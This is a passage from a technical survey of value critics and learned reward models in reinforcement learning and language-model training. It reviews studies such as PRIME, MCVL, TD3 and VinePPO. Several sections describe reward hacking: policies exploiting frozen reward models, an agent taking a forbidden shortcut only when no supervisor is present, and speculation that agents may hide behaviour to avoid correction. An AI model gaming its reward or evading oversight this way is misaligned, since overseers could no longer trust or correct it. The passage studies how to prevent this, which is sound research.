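Experiments with learned reward models show what updating can achieve in large networks. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, present a method called PRIME, which keeps training its process reward model alongside the policy. This is usually impractical, because someone has to label individual steps. PRIME needs only the final mark. Its evaluator is a second language model, π_φ, and the score for each token is

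r(yₜ) = β log [ π_φ(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) ]

where yₜ is the token, π_ref is a reference model and β is a constant. Training adjusts π_φ so that the sum of these scores over a whole response predicts whether the checker will accept it. The policy then receives the token scores in addition to the checker's mark.

Cui and colleagues compared how accurately three evaluators told correct responses from wrong ones on mathematics and coding problems. They trained the first on 500,000 additional examples before the run, then froze it. The second had the same preparation but kept learning from the policy's attempts. The third began as a copy of the policy's starting model and learned only during the run. The frozen evaluator started with high accuracy and gradually lost it, while the other two became more accurate. The paper shows these accuracies only as curves, on a scale from 0.50 to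 0.75. The policy also did better with the second evaluator than with the frozen one.

The evaluator that started as a copy of the policy's starting model led to the best policy. Cui and colleagues suspect that it was better suited to the policy's own responses. The evaluator and the policy may still have shared errors, but if so, those errors did not stop this evaluator from outperforming one with far more preparation.

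Updating the evaluator took 151 of the 680 seconds in each training step. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 over seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for the same critic-free method using only the checker's mark. The evaluator's learning rate was twice the policy's throughout, whereas the theory requires that ratio to grow. In another test, updating the evaluator just before it scored each batch made it more accurate but left the policy's rewards about the same.

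Cui and colleagues compare their token scores to potential-based shaping. But these scores add up to the evaluator's score for the whole response, so the potential is not zero at the end, and shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same does not apply. Continued updating of the evaluator, rather than that guarantee, limits how much the policy gains from responses that the evaluator overrates.

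*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharper contrast when a reward model scored only complete answers. With a frozen reward model, training collapsed around step 120. Average reward rose to nearly 1.0, while accuracy on 500 math problems fell from about 58% to below 52%. With an updated reward model, average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

For each update, Hong and colleagues paired one of the policy's correct answers with a wrong version of it written by another language model. The wrong examples therefore did not include the policy's own reward hacks, so the reward model had to generalise to recognise them. They chose the correct answers with a rule-based checker. On a benchmark, 96% of the answers the checker accepted were correct, but it recognised only 63% of all correct answers.

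Both experiments used an evaluator's scores as reward, so they show that updating the evaluator reduces reward hacking. A PPO critic learns from outcomes in much the same way and has less influence on the policy, so updating it should also help. However, the updates in both experiments relied on a checker that was nearly always right when it accepted an answer.

### When the reward itself is wrong

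If the reward is corrupt, the same learning process moves the critic away from what the designers intended just as quickly. If an agent finds a trick that always earns 1 in a state where doing the task as intended is worth 0.2, 22 visits raise the critic's prediction from 0.2 to 0.92.

Developers can correct the reward when they notice such behaviour. Byrnes expects this to work until agents can plan well enough to anticipate the correction and hide what they are doing. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes to stop the agent from learning from suspicious rewards. In this method (MCVL), the agent first uses experience that contains no hacking to learn a critic and a reward model that predicts the reward for each action.

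When a new reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, MCVL copies the agent's networks twice. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of updates. It then runs both of the resulting policies for n steps and scores each run with

Ĝ = R̂₀ + γR̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ Q̂(sₙ, aₙ)

where R̂ is the reward model's prediction at each step. The reward model and critic stay frozen during the comparison. The agent keeps the new experience only if learning from it does not lower the score. Otherwise it discards the experience and starts a new attempt. Between comparisons, the reward model and critic continue to learn from whatever the agent has kept.

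In one test environment, the agent should push a box upward, but a faulty cell pays +5 whenever the agent steps on it. An agent that learns from this reward keeps returning to the cell and pushes the box down. The reward model has not learned to predict the +5, so it gives this behaviour a low score, and MCVL rejects the experience. In a variant where the +5 does not interfere with moving the box up, MCVL accepts it, so the method does not reject a reward merely because it is unexpected.

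Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the score is always within ε of the return the designers intended, accepting an experience can lower the forecast policy's intended return by at most 2ε, because the two scores can each be wrong by ε in opposite directions. With the settings of most of the small grid worlds (γ = 0.95 and n = 30), this guarantee depends mainly on the reward model, because its error recurs at each step and can be multiplied by up to 15.7 in the score. An error in the critic is multiplied by only 0.21.

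The experiments tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten random seeds each. Ordinary agents hacked the reward. In all seven environments, MCVL's true performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the intended reward. A further comparison removed the screening and trained the agent on predictions from the reward model, which was frozen after its initial training.

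| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Frozen reward model without screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box Moving | A faulty cell pays +5 | Matched training on the intended reward |
| Absent Supervisor | The penalty for a forbidden shortcut applies only when a supervisor is present | Performance collapsed |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | Observed reward rose and true performance fell |
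| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes rocks pay +10 instead of −1 | Matched |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the arm in one small region pays +50 | Matched |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays a bonus | Matched on average |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Running with the front tip too low pays a bonus | Matched |

In five of the seven tasks, stopping the reward model from learning was enough, and the screening added little. But a policy can exploit errors in a frozen reward model, which PRIME was meant to prevent. In one Ant run, this drove the predicted return far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

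Another variant shows how soon an updating evaluator can start rating a hack highly. It compared the policy before and after each update, without forecasting further ahead, and did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changed only once the critic had begun to rate the new behaviour highly, and by then the reward model did too.

MCVL depends heavily on its initial training data. Without initial training, it did no better than an ordinary agent. In Tomato Watering, it worked only because Opryshko and colleagues gave it a world model that stayed accurate despite the bucket. In Absent Supervisor, it became less reliable when they drew ten supervisors instead of one, a purely visual change. It also cannot help when the evaluator has already learned to value the flawed reward. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts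 repeatedly instead of following the course.

Irreversible actions were a problem here too. In Rocks and Diamonds, nothing can move a rock out of the goal area once the agent has pushed it in, so comparisons that started from that point always gave the same result. Opryshko and colleagues had to start them from the beginning of the task instead.

The screening made training 1.8 times slower for Reacher, 3.0 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah. It would be much harder to use with language models. A single check in two of the grid worlds takes 10,000 trial updates to a small network, while Cui and colleagues' entire 800-step run made only 3,200 updates to the policy.

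## Critic ensembles and pessimistic estimates

Further training corrects an overestimate only after the policy has acted on it. Developers can try to catch such errors earlier by training several critics for the same task and treating disagreement between them as a warning. This fails if the critics all make the same mistake, because their predictions then agree.

### Three ways to combine critics

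A program with K critics gets K predictions for each action. It can score the action by their average, their minimum, or their average minus β times their standard deviation, where β sets how much disagreement lowers the score. The table compares these rules in an invented example with three critics and β = 1.

| Action | True value | Critics' predictions | Average | Minimum | Average minus one standard deviation |
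| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Between A and B, the average ranks B higher because one critic badly overestimates it, while the two pessimistic rules correctly rank A higher. All three rules rank C highest, although it is the worst action, because every critic overestimates it by about the same amount.

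With two critics, taking the lower prediction gives the same estimate as subtracting one standard deviation from the average, because the standard deviation of two predictions is half the gap between them.

### TD3 and the lower of two critics

The best-known pessimistic method comes from Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. They first checked whether actor-critic methods overestimate at all, since an actor that follows the critic's gradient never takes an explicit maximum over actions. They trained DDPG for a million steps on each of two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. During training, they compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 new episodes run with the current policy. The predictions were clearly too high on both robots, though the paper shows the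 gap only as curves.

Separating the choice of actions from their valuation, as in Double DQN, barely reduced overestimation. The actor changes slowly, so the current critic and its older copy were too similar for either to correct the other's errors. Training two actors, each with its own critic, reduced the overestimation but did not remove it. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the two critics were not fully independent, because they learned from the same stored experience and each supplied the other's training targets.

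Their method, TD3, keeps one actor and two critics, along with a slowly changing copy of each network. It repeats these steps:

1. The actor chooses an action, and the program adds some random noise. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in memory.
2. The program draws 100 stored steps at random.
3. For each one, the actor's slow copy chooses an action a′ for the next state s′. The program adds a little noise to a′ so that a narrow peak in the critics' estimates has less effect.
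4. The slow copies of both critics score a′, and the program builds a target from the lower score: y = r + γ min(Q̂₁(s′, a′), Q̂₂(s′, a′)).
5. Both critics adjust their predictions for the stored action toward y.
6. After every second update of the critics, the actor follows the gradient of the first critic, and each slow copy moves 0.5% of the way toward its current network.

The minimum appears only in the critics' targets. The actor still climbs the estimate of a single critic, so the protection is indirect.

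The next table shows average returns over ten runs. The middle column is for TD3 without the minimum, and the last is for the two actor-critic pairs with TD3's other improvements.

| Simulated robot | TD3 | Without the minimum | Two actor-critic pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,434 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 1,774 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 3,100 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 2,446 |

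Taking the lower estimate raised returns by about 80% on Hopper and Walker2d and nearly fivefold on Ant, but made little difference on HalfCheetah. This is good evidence that overestimation harms a policy trained directly to maximize its critic's scores, but weaker evidence that it harms PPO, whose policy never follows the critic's gradient.

### REDQ and conservative Q-learning

Taking the minimum over more critics gives lower estimates, which can become too low. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces REDQ, which controls the amount of pessimism separately from the size of the ensemble. REDQ trains ten critics but builds each target from the lower estimate of two drawn at random. It trains the actor to maximize the average estimate of all ten. If the critics' errors are independent and average zero, the target's bias depends on how many critics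 are drawn, not on how many are trained. Adding critics only makes the average less noisy.

REDQ updates its critics 20 times for every step of new experience, which lets it learn from little data. On the Ant task, its critics slightly underestimated values, by a similar amount across states. Chen and colleagues consider this consistency as important as a small average error, because uniform errors do little harm. When SAC also made 20 updates per step, its errors were very uneven and it learned poorly.

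Pessimism does not require an ensemble. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) designed for fixed datasets, changes what the critic minimises:

α ( average Q̂ over the policy's actions − average Q̂ over the dataset's actions ) + ½ · average (Q̂(s, a) − y)²

The last term is the usual squared error. The first term lowers the critic's estimates for actions the policy favours and raises them for actions in the data, with α setting the strength. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in simple settings, a large enough α keeps the critic's average over the policy's actions at or below the true value, though the critic may still overestimate the value of individual actions.

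"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" reports a test of how well taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble of critics prevents overestimation on a fixed dataset. On three Hopper datasets, CQL's value predictions were between 7 and 43 too low. The lowest of two critics was too high by at least 3.7 million, and the lowest of 20 was too high by between about 2,500 and 885,000. For comparison, TD3's total return on Hopper was about 3,300. The larger ensemble did much better than the pair but was still badly wrong, possibly because all 20 critics overrated the same unfamiliar actions.

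### What disagreement cannot reveal

The effect of shared errors can be calculated. Suppose each critic's error has variance σ², and any two critics' errors have correlation ρ, between 0 and 1. Each error can then be written as

eᵢ = c + zᵢ

where c is the same for every critic and has variance ρσ². The zᵢ are independent of c and of one another, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging K critics leaves c unchanged and divides the variance of the private part by K, so the average has error variance

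σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

The difference between any two critics is zᵢ − zⱼ, in which c cancels. The expected spread of their predictions, measured by the usual sample variance, is therefore

σ²(1 − ρ)

The table gives both quantities for σ² = 1.

| Correlation | Error variance, average of 2 critics | Average of 5 | Average of 20 | Expected spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
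| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

When critics' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the spread of their estimates reflects only a tenth of each critic's error variance, and averaging even an unlimited number of critics would remove only that tenth. Taking the minimum is no better at detecting the rest, which the critics share. If two critics have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the lower estimate is on average σ√((1 − ρ)/π) below their mean, which is 0.56σ for independent critics but only 0.18σ at ρ = 0.9.

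A developer normally sees the spread of the critics' predictions but not the correlation between their errors. Suppose five critics' predictions for a state have a standard deviation of 0.03. If their errors are independent, the average prediction has a typical error of about 0.013. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error with the same spread is 0.091, about seven times as large.

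The correlation between critics' errors can also vary between states. Critics might make unrelated errors on ordinary programming tasks but all overrate a certain kind of shortcut. The average correlation could then be low, even though the critics would barely disagree about the shortcut. A penalty on disagreement would discourage the policy from exploiting errors that only one critic makes, so it would gain the most from exploiting the shared ones. In an online discussion of Turner's argument about graders, one participant suggested choosing plans that many different graders rate highly and similarly, but suspected that a superintelligence could still exploit the graders.

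Disagreement can also raise false alarms. *BCPPO* (2026), a method for safe reinforcement learning, trains several critics to predict future costs, such as damage from collisions, and penalises the actor where they disagree. The paper notes that disagreement may come from limited data or unstable training and does not prove that an action is unsafe. Disagreement also doesn't measure how random the outcome is, since critics can all agree that an action has a 50% chance of success.

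### Why critics should not share training targets

TD3 and REDQ train every critic toward the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that this common practice can make estimates optimistic. They compare two ways of training critic i. With independent targets, it learns from its own prediction for the next state:

yᵢ = r + γQ̂ᵢ(s′, a′)

With shared targets, every critic learns from the same number, the ensemble's average minus its standard deviation:

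y = r + γ( average Q̂(s′, a′) − standard deviation )

Under both schemes, the program subtracts the standard deviation when it uses the finished critics. With independent targets, this is the only penalty, and it cannot raise the estimate because a standard deviation is never negative. Shared targets also apply penalties during training, and lowering a neural network's target for one state can raise its prediction for another. Suppose that lowering one state's target by 0.2 raises the prediction for a very different state by 0.1. If the second state's own penalty is 0.05, its final estimate is 0.05 higher than it would be without any penalties.

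Ghasemipour and colleagues derived this result for infinitely wide networks and then tested it with simple linear critics on randomly generated data. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which training could diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, shared targets gave at least one action a bonus instead of a penalty.

The paper's own method, MSG, uses independent targets and trains the actor on the critics' average estimate minus 4 or 8 standard deviations. In one test, a simulated ant had to reach the far corner of a maze after training only on recordings of other journeys. On one version of the largest maze, MSG scored 72.6 with 64 critics and 46.8 with four, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 39.6 and CQL scored 15.8. Ensembles of both sizes failed completely on the mazes when they used shared targets, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

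The networks themselves also needed to be independent. Training one network with several output heads took much less compute but failed on the mazes with most settings. Even with separate networks, MSG sometimes needed an additional penalty like CQL's when the data contained only expert behaviour, because the critics had no examples of poor actions to learn from.

These results come from fixed datasets. TD3 and REDQ learn well with shared targets when they can keep interacting with the environment, so shared targets can still be useful. But the flaw weakens the assumption that a pessimistic formula always produces a pessimistic critic.

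### Evidence from reward models

Much of the evidence on language model ensembles comes from reward models, so it concerns reward hacking. But it also shows how often models trained for the same task share errors.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment to label the training data for smaller reward models, which they combined in groups of five. The models in each group started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random initialisation of the output layer and the order of the data. The researchers compared using the average of the five scores, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

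In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final score from the large model by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With these noisy labels, choosing by the average eventually lowered the true score, but choosing by the minimum or the variance-penalised average did not. Under PPO, these pessimistic rules reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original policy eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

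In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times so that they could compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one.

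Ensembles helped more when their reward models came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-N selection for summaries of Reddit posts, summaries chosen by these ensembles beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from one pretraining run and 85.3% for individual reward models. Reward models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate the same answers. The ordering was the same in reinforcement learning, where ensembles from different pretraining runs had the least reward hacking.

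Five hacks survived even in the most diverse ensembles. An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, a format found in about 8% of the answers people had preferred. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for text far from their training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

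The difference between the two studies may partly reflect how they measured success. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, a flaw that the small reward models learned from the large one would not count as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem. A judge trained on the same preferences as their reward models detected less reward hacking than a judge that had not seen those preferences. Consistent with these findings, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy it produces approaches the best policy for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

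Separate networks may matter less for reward models than for critics. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output heads worked about as well under PPO as three separate models. Ghasemipour and colleagues' multi-headed critics, however, failed on the mazes. A likely reason is that reward models learn from fixed labels, while bootstrapping critics learn partly from their own predictions, so an error in the shared layers can feed back into the critics' training targets.

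### Two small critics for a language model

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested an ensemble of small critics in language-model training, to avoid needing a critic as large as the policy. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters could help train a policy with 8 billion, but less well than a full-sized critic. Adding a second small critic gave little improvement because both started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so their predictions were almost identical.

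To make the critics differ, Liu and colleagues gave each critic a different half of the responses to every problem. They didn't give the critics different problems, because that could make their predictions diverge unpredictably. Splitting the responses made the predictions differ much more, and their average trained the policy better.

Greater disagreement doesn't show that the critics had lost their shared errors. Suppose each of two original critics has an error variance of 1, with 0.6 inherited from the base model, 0.3 caused by the limited sample of responses and 0.1 caused by random initialisation. If both critics use all the data, only the last part differs between them, so the expected spread is 0.1 and their average has an error variance of 0.95. If each gets a separate half of the data, the sampling part doubles to 0.6 but becomes independent. The spread rises to 0.7, but the average's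 error variance is still 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.95. In this simplified calculation, splitting the data adds sampling error to the spread without making the average more accurate, and the spread still doesn't include the inherited error.

The method, called AsyPPO, also uses the spread to decide how the policy should learn. It ranks all the states in a batch by how far the critics disagree and makes two changes:

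- In the 20% of states where the critics agree most, it sets the advantage to zero, so the policy does not learn from the actions taken there. Liu and colleagues argue that such states are familiar and offer little to learn.
- In the 20% where they disagree most, it removes the bonus that otherwise rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. The affected words were mostly adverbs and interjections that had little to do with the reasoning.

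In tests on mathematics problems, the first change raised accuracy by about 6 points when the policy reused each response for four updates. The second raised it by about 7 points compared with applying the bonus everywhere. Overall, AsyPPO outperformed ordinary PPO by more than 6% on a policy with 4 billion parameters and by about 3% on policies with 8 and 14 billion. With two critics of 4 billion parameters each, it beat GRPO by about 3 points on the largest policy. It also used 20% less peak memory than ordinary PPO. Using more than two critics added little benefit.

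AsyPPO treats agreement between its critics as a sign that a state is uninformative, but critics also agree when they share the same error. Setting the advantage to zero at such a state keeps that error from affecting the policy there. It also keeps the policy from learning from the real outcome, which could have corrected a mistake that neither critic detected.

Averaging the two critics worked better than taking their minimum, and Liu and colleagues conclude that overestimation is probably not a major problem in this kind of training. This is consistent with there being few clear cases of a language model exploiting its PPO critic. The result is only indirect evidence, though, because taking the minimum has little effect in PPO when it lowers neighbouring predictions equally. The models also all came from the Qwen3 family, and Liu and colleagues leave critics from different families to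 future work.

Some training methods from 2026 try to make one critic reliable instead. *T1* (2026), a method for training agents that work in a computer terminal, uses a single critic as large as the policy. It trains the critic before the policy starts learning, then gives it a learning rate 15 times the policy's. It also sets λ to 1, so the critic serves only as a baseline. Qi and colleagues restrict their critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards and train it on real outcomes. Their critic can't predict 3 million for a task with a maximum reward of 1, but it can still predict 0.9 for a solution that will fail.

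### The costs of pessimism

Fujimoto and colleagues argue that underestimates do less harm than overestimates, because the policy avoids underrated actions and so does not spread the error. But underestimates also tend to last, and taking the minimum produces more of them. Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.5 and both critics estimate it correctly. An unfamiliar action is worth 0.7, but the critics estimate 0.9 and 0.4. A policy that uses their average, 0.65, tries the unfamiliar action, and the critics soon learn its value. A policy that uses the minimum, 0.4, stays with the familiar action.

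Critics often disagree most about actions that the policy has rarely tried, so penalising disagreement discourages exploration. Some exploration methods instead add a bonus for uncertainty. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that independently trained critics could supply such a bonus when an agent can gather new data. Pessimism makes more sense on a fixed dataset, where the agent cannot explore.

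Several experiments show that taking the minimum of the critics' estimates can hurt performance. When Fujimoto and colleagues added the minimum to their improved version of DDPG, without TD3's other changes, returns on Ant rose from 564 to 3,819 but returns on HalfCheetah fell from 8,401 to 6,470. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, taking the minimum over too many critics made the estimates so low that learning became difficult. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that taking the minimum of even two critics causes underestimation.

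Later methods try to limit this. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines conservative estimates with targets that use several recorded steps instead of one, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the policy that collected the data. The method outperformed earlier single-step methods on a standard set of offline tasks. Kim and Oh also prove that it can match or exceed the data-collecting policy while being less pessimistic than CQL.

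In PPO, the harm from pessimistic value estimates depends on λ. At λ = 1, the pessimism cancels out on average. At lower values, a penalty for disagreement among the critics reduces the advantage of any step that leads to an unfamiliar state. For a language model, such a state could be a dead end or an original approach to a proof.

Ensembles also take more computing power. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' tests, training with four separate critics ran at 64% of the speed of training with one, and training with 64 critics ran at 11%. Those critics were small networks, whereas a recipe like *T1*'s would need another full-sized language model for each added critic.

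## Testing the critic on held-out data

Critics that share an error will make similar predictions, so researchers need real outcomes to expose it. The direct test compares the critic's prediction with a Monte Carlo value estimate. This is simple to set up for a language model because a state is text that researchers can feed back to the policy as often as they like.

### Precision and cost

If the true value of a state is V, the success rate over K continuations has a standard error of

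√(V(1 − V)/K)

| Continuations (K) | Standard error at V = 0.5 | Standard error at V = 0.9 | Standard error of the difference between two states at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The last column matters most for critic exploitation, which depends on how the critic rates one state relative to another. With 32 continuations per state, a real difference of 0.1 between two states is smaller than the sampling error.

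Sampling noise also makes every critic look worse than it is. On average, the squared gap between a prediction and the measured success rate is

(V̂ − V)² + V(1 − V)/K

The second term does not depend on the critic, so researchers can rank two critics with only one continuation per state, provided they use the same outcomes for both and average over enough states. They need many continuations per state only to find out where a critic is wrong and by how much.

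Sampling these continuations can take more compute than the training. Wang and colleagues took eight responses to each of 64 problems, at five checkpoints and for two training methods, and sampled 128 continuations from each of nine points in every response. The total was 5.9 million continuations, or about 2.9 million per method. By the last checkpoint, each method had generated at most 256,000 responses for training. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* reduced the sampling by starting with 128 continuations per state and adding more, up to 256, only while the 95% confidence interval was wider than 0.04 on either side. States with values near 0 or 1 reach that precision quickly. A state with a value of 0.5 would need about 600 continuations, so the limit of 256 leaves its interval at about 0.06 on either side.

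This test cannot be run on some agents, because continuing a half-finished software task requires restoring the computer to its exact state at that moment, which is impossible in environments that allow only one attempt.

### A critic that looked well trained

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested critics from PPO runs they had tuned extensively, comparing the predictions with reference values that were each estimated from 256 continuations. The critics scored well on a standard measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9. But for a policy with 7 billion parameters working on competition mathematics, few of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the reference value early in training, and that share rose only to 65%. The critic often gave high values to states from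 which the policy almost always failed, and low values to promising states.

A critic can have high explained variance even if it ignores everything the policy writes. Suppose the policy solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that recognises the problem and predicts 0.95 or 0.05 at every token has an explained variance of 0.81, but its predictions give no information about which steps helped. Li and colleagues' critic behaved much like this. It separated easy problems from hard ones but could not rank unfinished attempts at the same problem.

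Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave the highest score to the best one. For most of training it did little better than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. The paper's own method, which normally uses nine fresh continuations per state, picked the best step with high accuracy, so the steps were not too close in value to tell apart.

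The critic's errors grew toward the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorised the opening steps, which tend to resemble those in the training data, and could not generalise to the more varied later steps. Estimates from continuations became more accurate toward the end, because the outcome was closer to settled by then.

Their method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with continuations during training, so the policy has no critic to exploit. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in less total time. The computation required rises steeply with response length, because a longer response has more points to continue from and each continuation is longer. Shan and colleagues estimate that VinePPO needs 4.3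 times PPO's computation per iteration with four continuations per point and responses averaging about 2,000 tokens. For agents that work for hours, developers can realistically use continuations only to test a critic on a sample of states.

### Why predictions stay flat

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, published in September 2026, calls the critic's failure to follow sharp changes in value "value flattening" and traces it partly to the critic's loss. With λ = 1 and a single mark R at the end, every token in a response has the same label. If v̄ is the average of the critic's predictions vₜ over the T tokens of a response, the loss on that response splits exactly into two parts:

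(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The first part depends only on the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so any rise or fall in them adds to the loss.

Suppose that halfway through a solution the policy takes a step that leaves it with either an 80% or a 20% chance of success, equally often. A flat critic that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 on every response. An accurate critic predicts 0.5 for the first half and then 0.8 or 0.2. When the policy succeeds despite having only a 20% chance, the accurate critic's loss is 0.445, much worse than the flat critic's, but over many responses its loss averages only 0.205. Accurate predictions therefore still beat flat ones on average under the variance penalty, but they incur a higher loss whenever the less likely outcome occurs. A critic that sees almost every state only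 once has to learn the jumps in value from such noisy examples.

The other suspected cause is the repetition of similar updates. Neighbouring states differ by one token, so the critic represents them in nearly the same way, and training on them changes its weights in nearly the same direction. Training on every token adds up thousands of these updates, which can make the predictions for neighbouring states more alike. The problem also appeared outside language, in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. As the grid grew and the training settings stayed the same, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate.

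The paper's remedy is to train the critic only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, plus 95% in responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic's squared error against continuations, after subtracting each response's average, was 36% lower than with ordinary PPO at the first point, 11% lower at the second and 21% lower at the third. The new critic was trained at these same points, so these figures do not show how well it did between them. On six example problems, however, it followed changes in value over the whole response more closely than the ordinary PPO critic did.

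The policy also improved, with average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rising from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. With 16 or 64 training points per response, most of the smaller model's gain disappeared. Three randomly placed points gave 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. If the variance penalty were the whole problem, three random points should also have helped, so the spacing of the points seems to matter at least as much as their number.

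As ordinary PPO continued, the critic's average prediction over a response became better at separating successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less and less within each response. A developer who looked only at the averages would have missed this flattening.

### Larger critics and reasoning critics

Shan and colleagues found that adding parameters did not make critics more accurate, although too little capacity is an obvious possible cause of inaccuracy. They froze a policy and trained ordinary critics with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, tuning the training for each size and repeating it with ten random seeds. On 14,190 states, with 16 continuations per state, critics of every size had similar errors, and the results varied widely between seeds.

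The proposed explanation is that a critic of this kind has to produce its prediction in one pass through the network. Theorists have constructed problems in which finding a state's value takes a long chain of dependent calculations. Under a widely held assumption, a transformer of fixed depth cannot complete such a chain in one pass. This does not prove that evaluating mathematics solutions is such a problem, but it suggested letting the critic reason in writing before it gives a score from 0 to 10. The reasoning critic had a lower error than the one-pass critic at every model size, and its error fell as the model grew.

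Shan and colleagues also tested how often each critic gave its highest score to the best of several candidate next passages.

| Candidates | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

Both critics are probably better than these figures suggest. The reference values come from 32 continuations per candidate, so a candidate sometimes has the highest measured success rate by chance. If the candidates' true values vary about as much as the sampling error, even a perfect critic would pick the candidate with the higher measured rate from a pair only 75% of the time. The comparison between the critics is still fair because both were scored against the same reference values.

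The next table gives the squared errors of both critics on problems progressively less like those they trained on.

| Problems | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR, the source of the training problems | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH-500, easier mathematics | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024, harder mathematics | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA, general science | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

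The reasoning critic's relative advantage was larger on unfamiliar problems. But errors did not rise steadily as problems became less familiar, and both critics had lower errors on AIME than on problems like those they were trained on. One likely reason is that a weak policy fails most AIME problems from almost any state, so a critic can be nearly right by always predicting a low value. A fair comparison between datasets would also report the error of a critic that predicts the same value for every state.

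The critic's greater accuracy improved training modestly. The policy trained with the reasoning critic averaged 51.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 50.9% for an ordinary critic (the mean of three runs) and 50.0% for GRPO. Training with the reasoning critic took about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO.

### Getting the direction of change right

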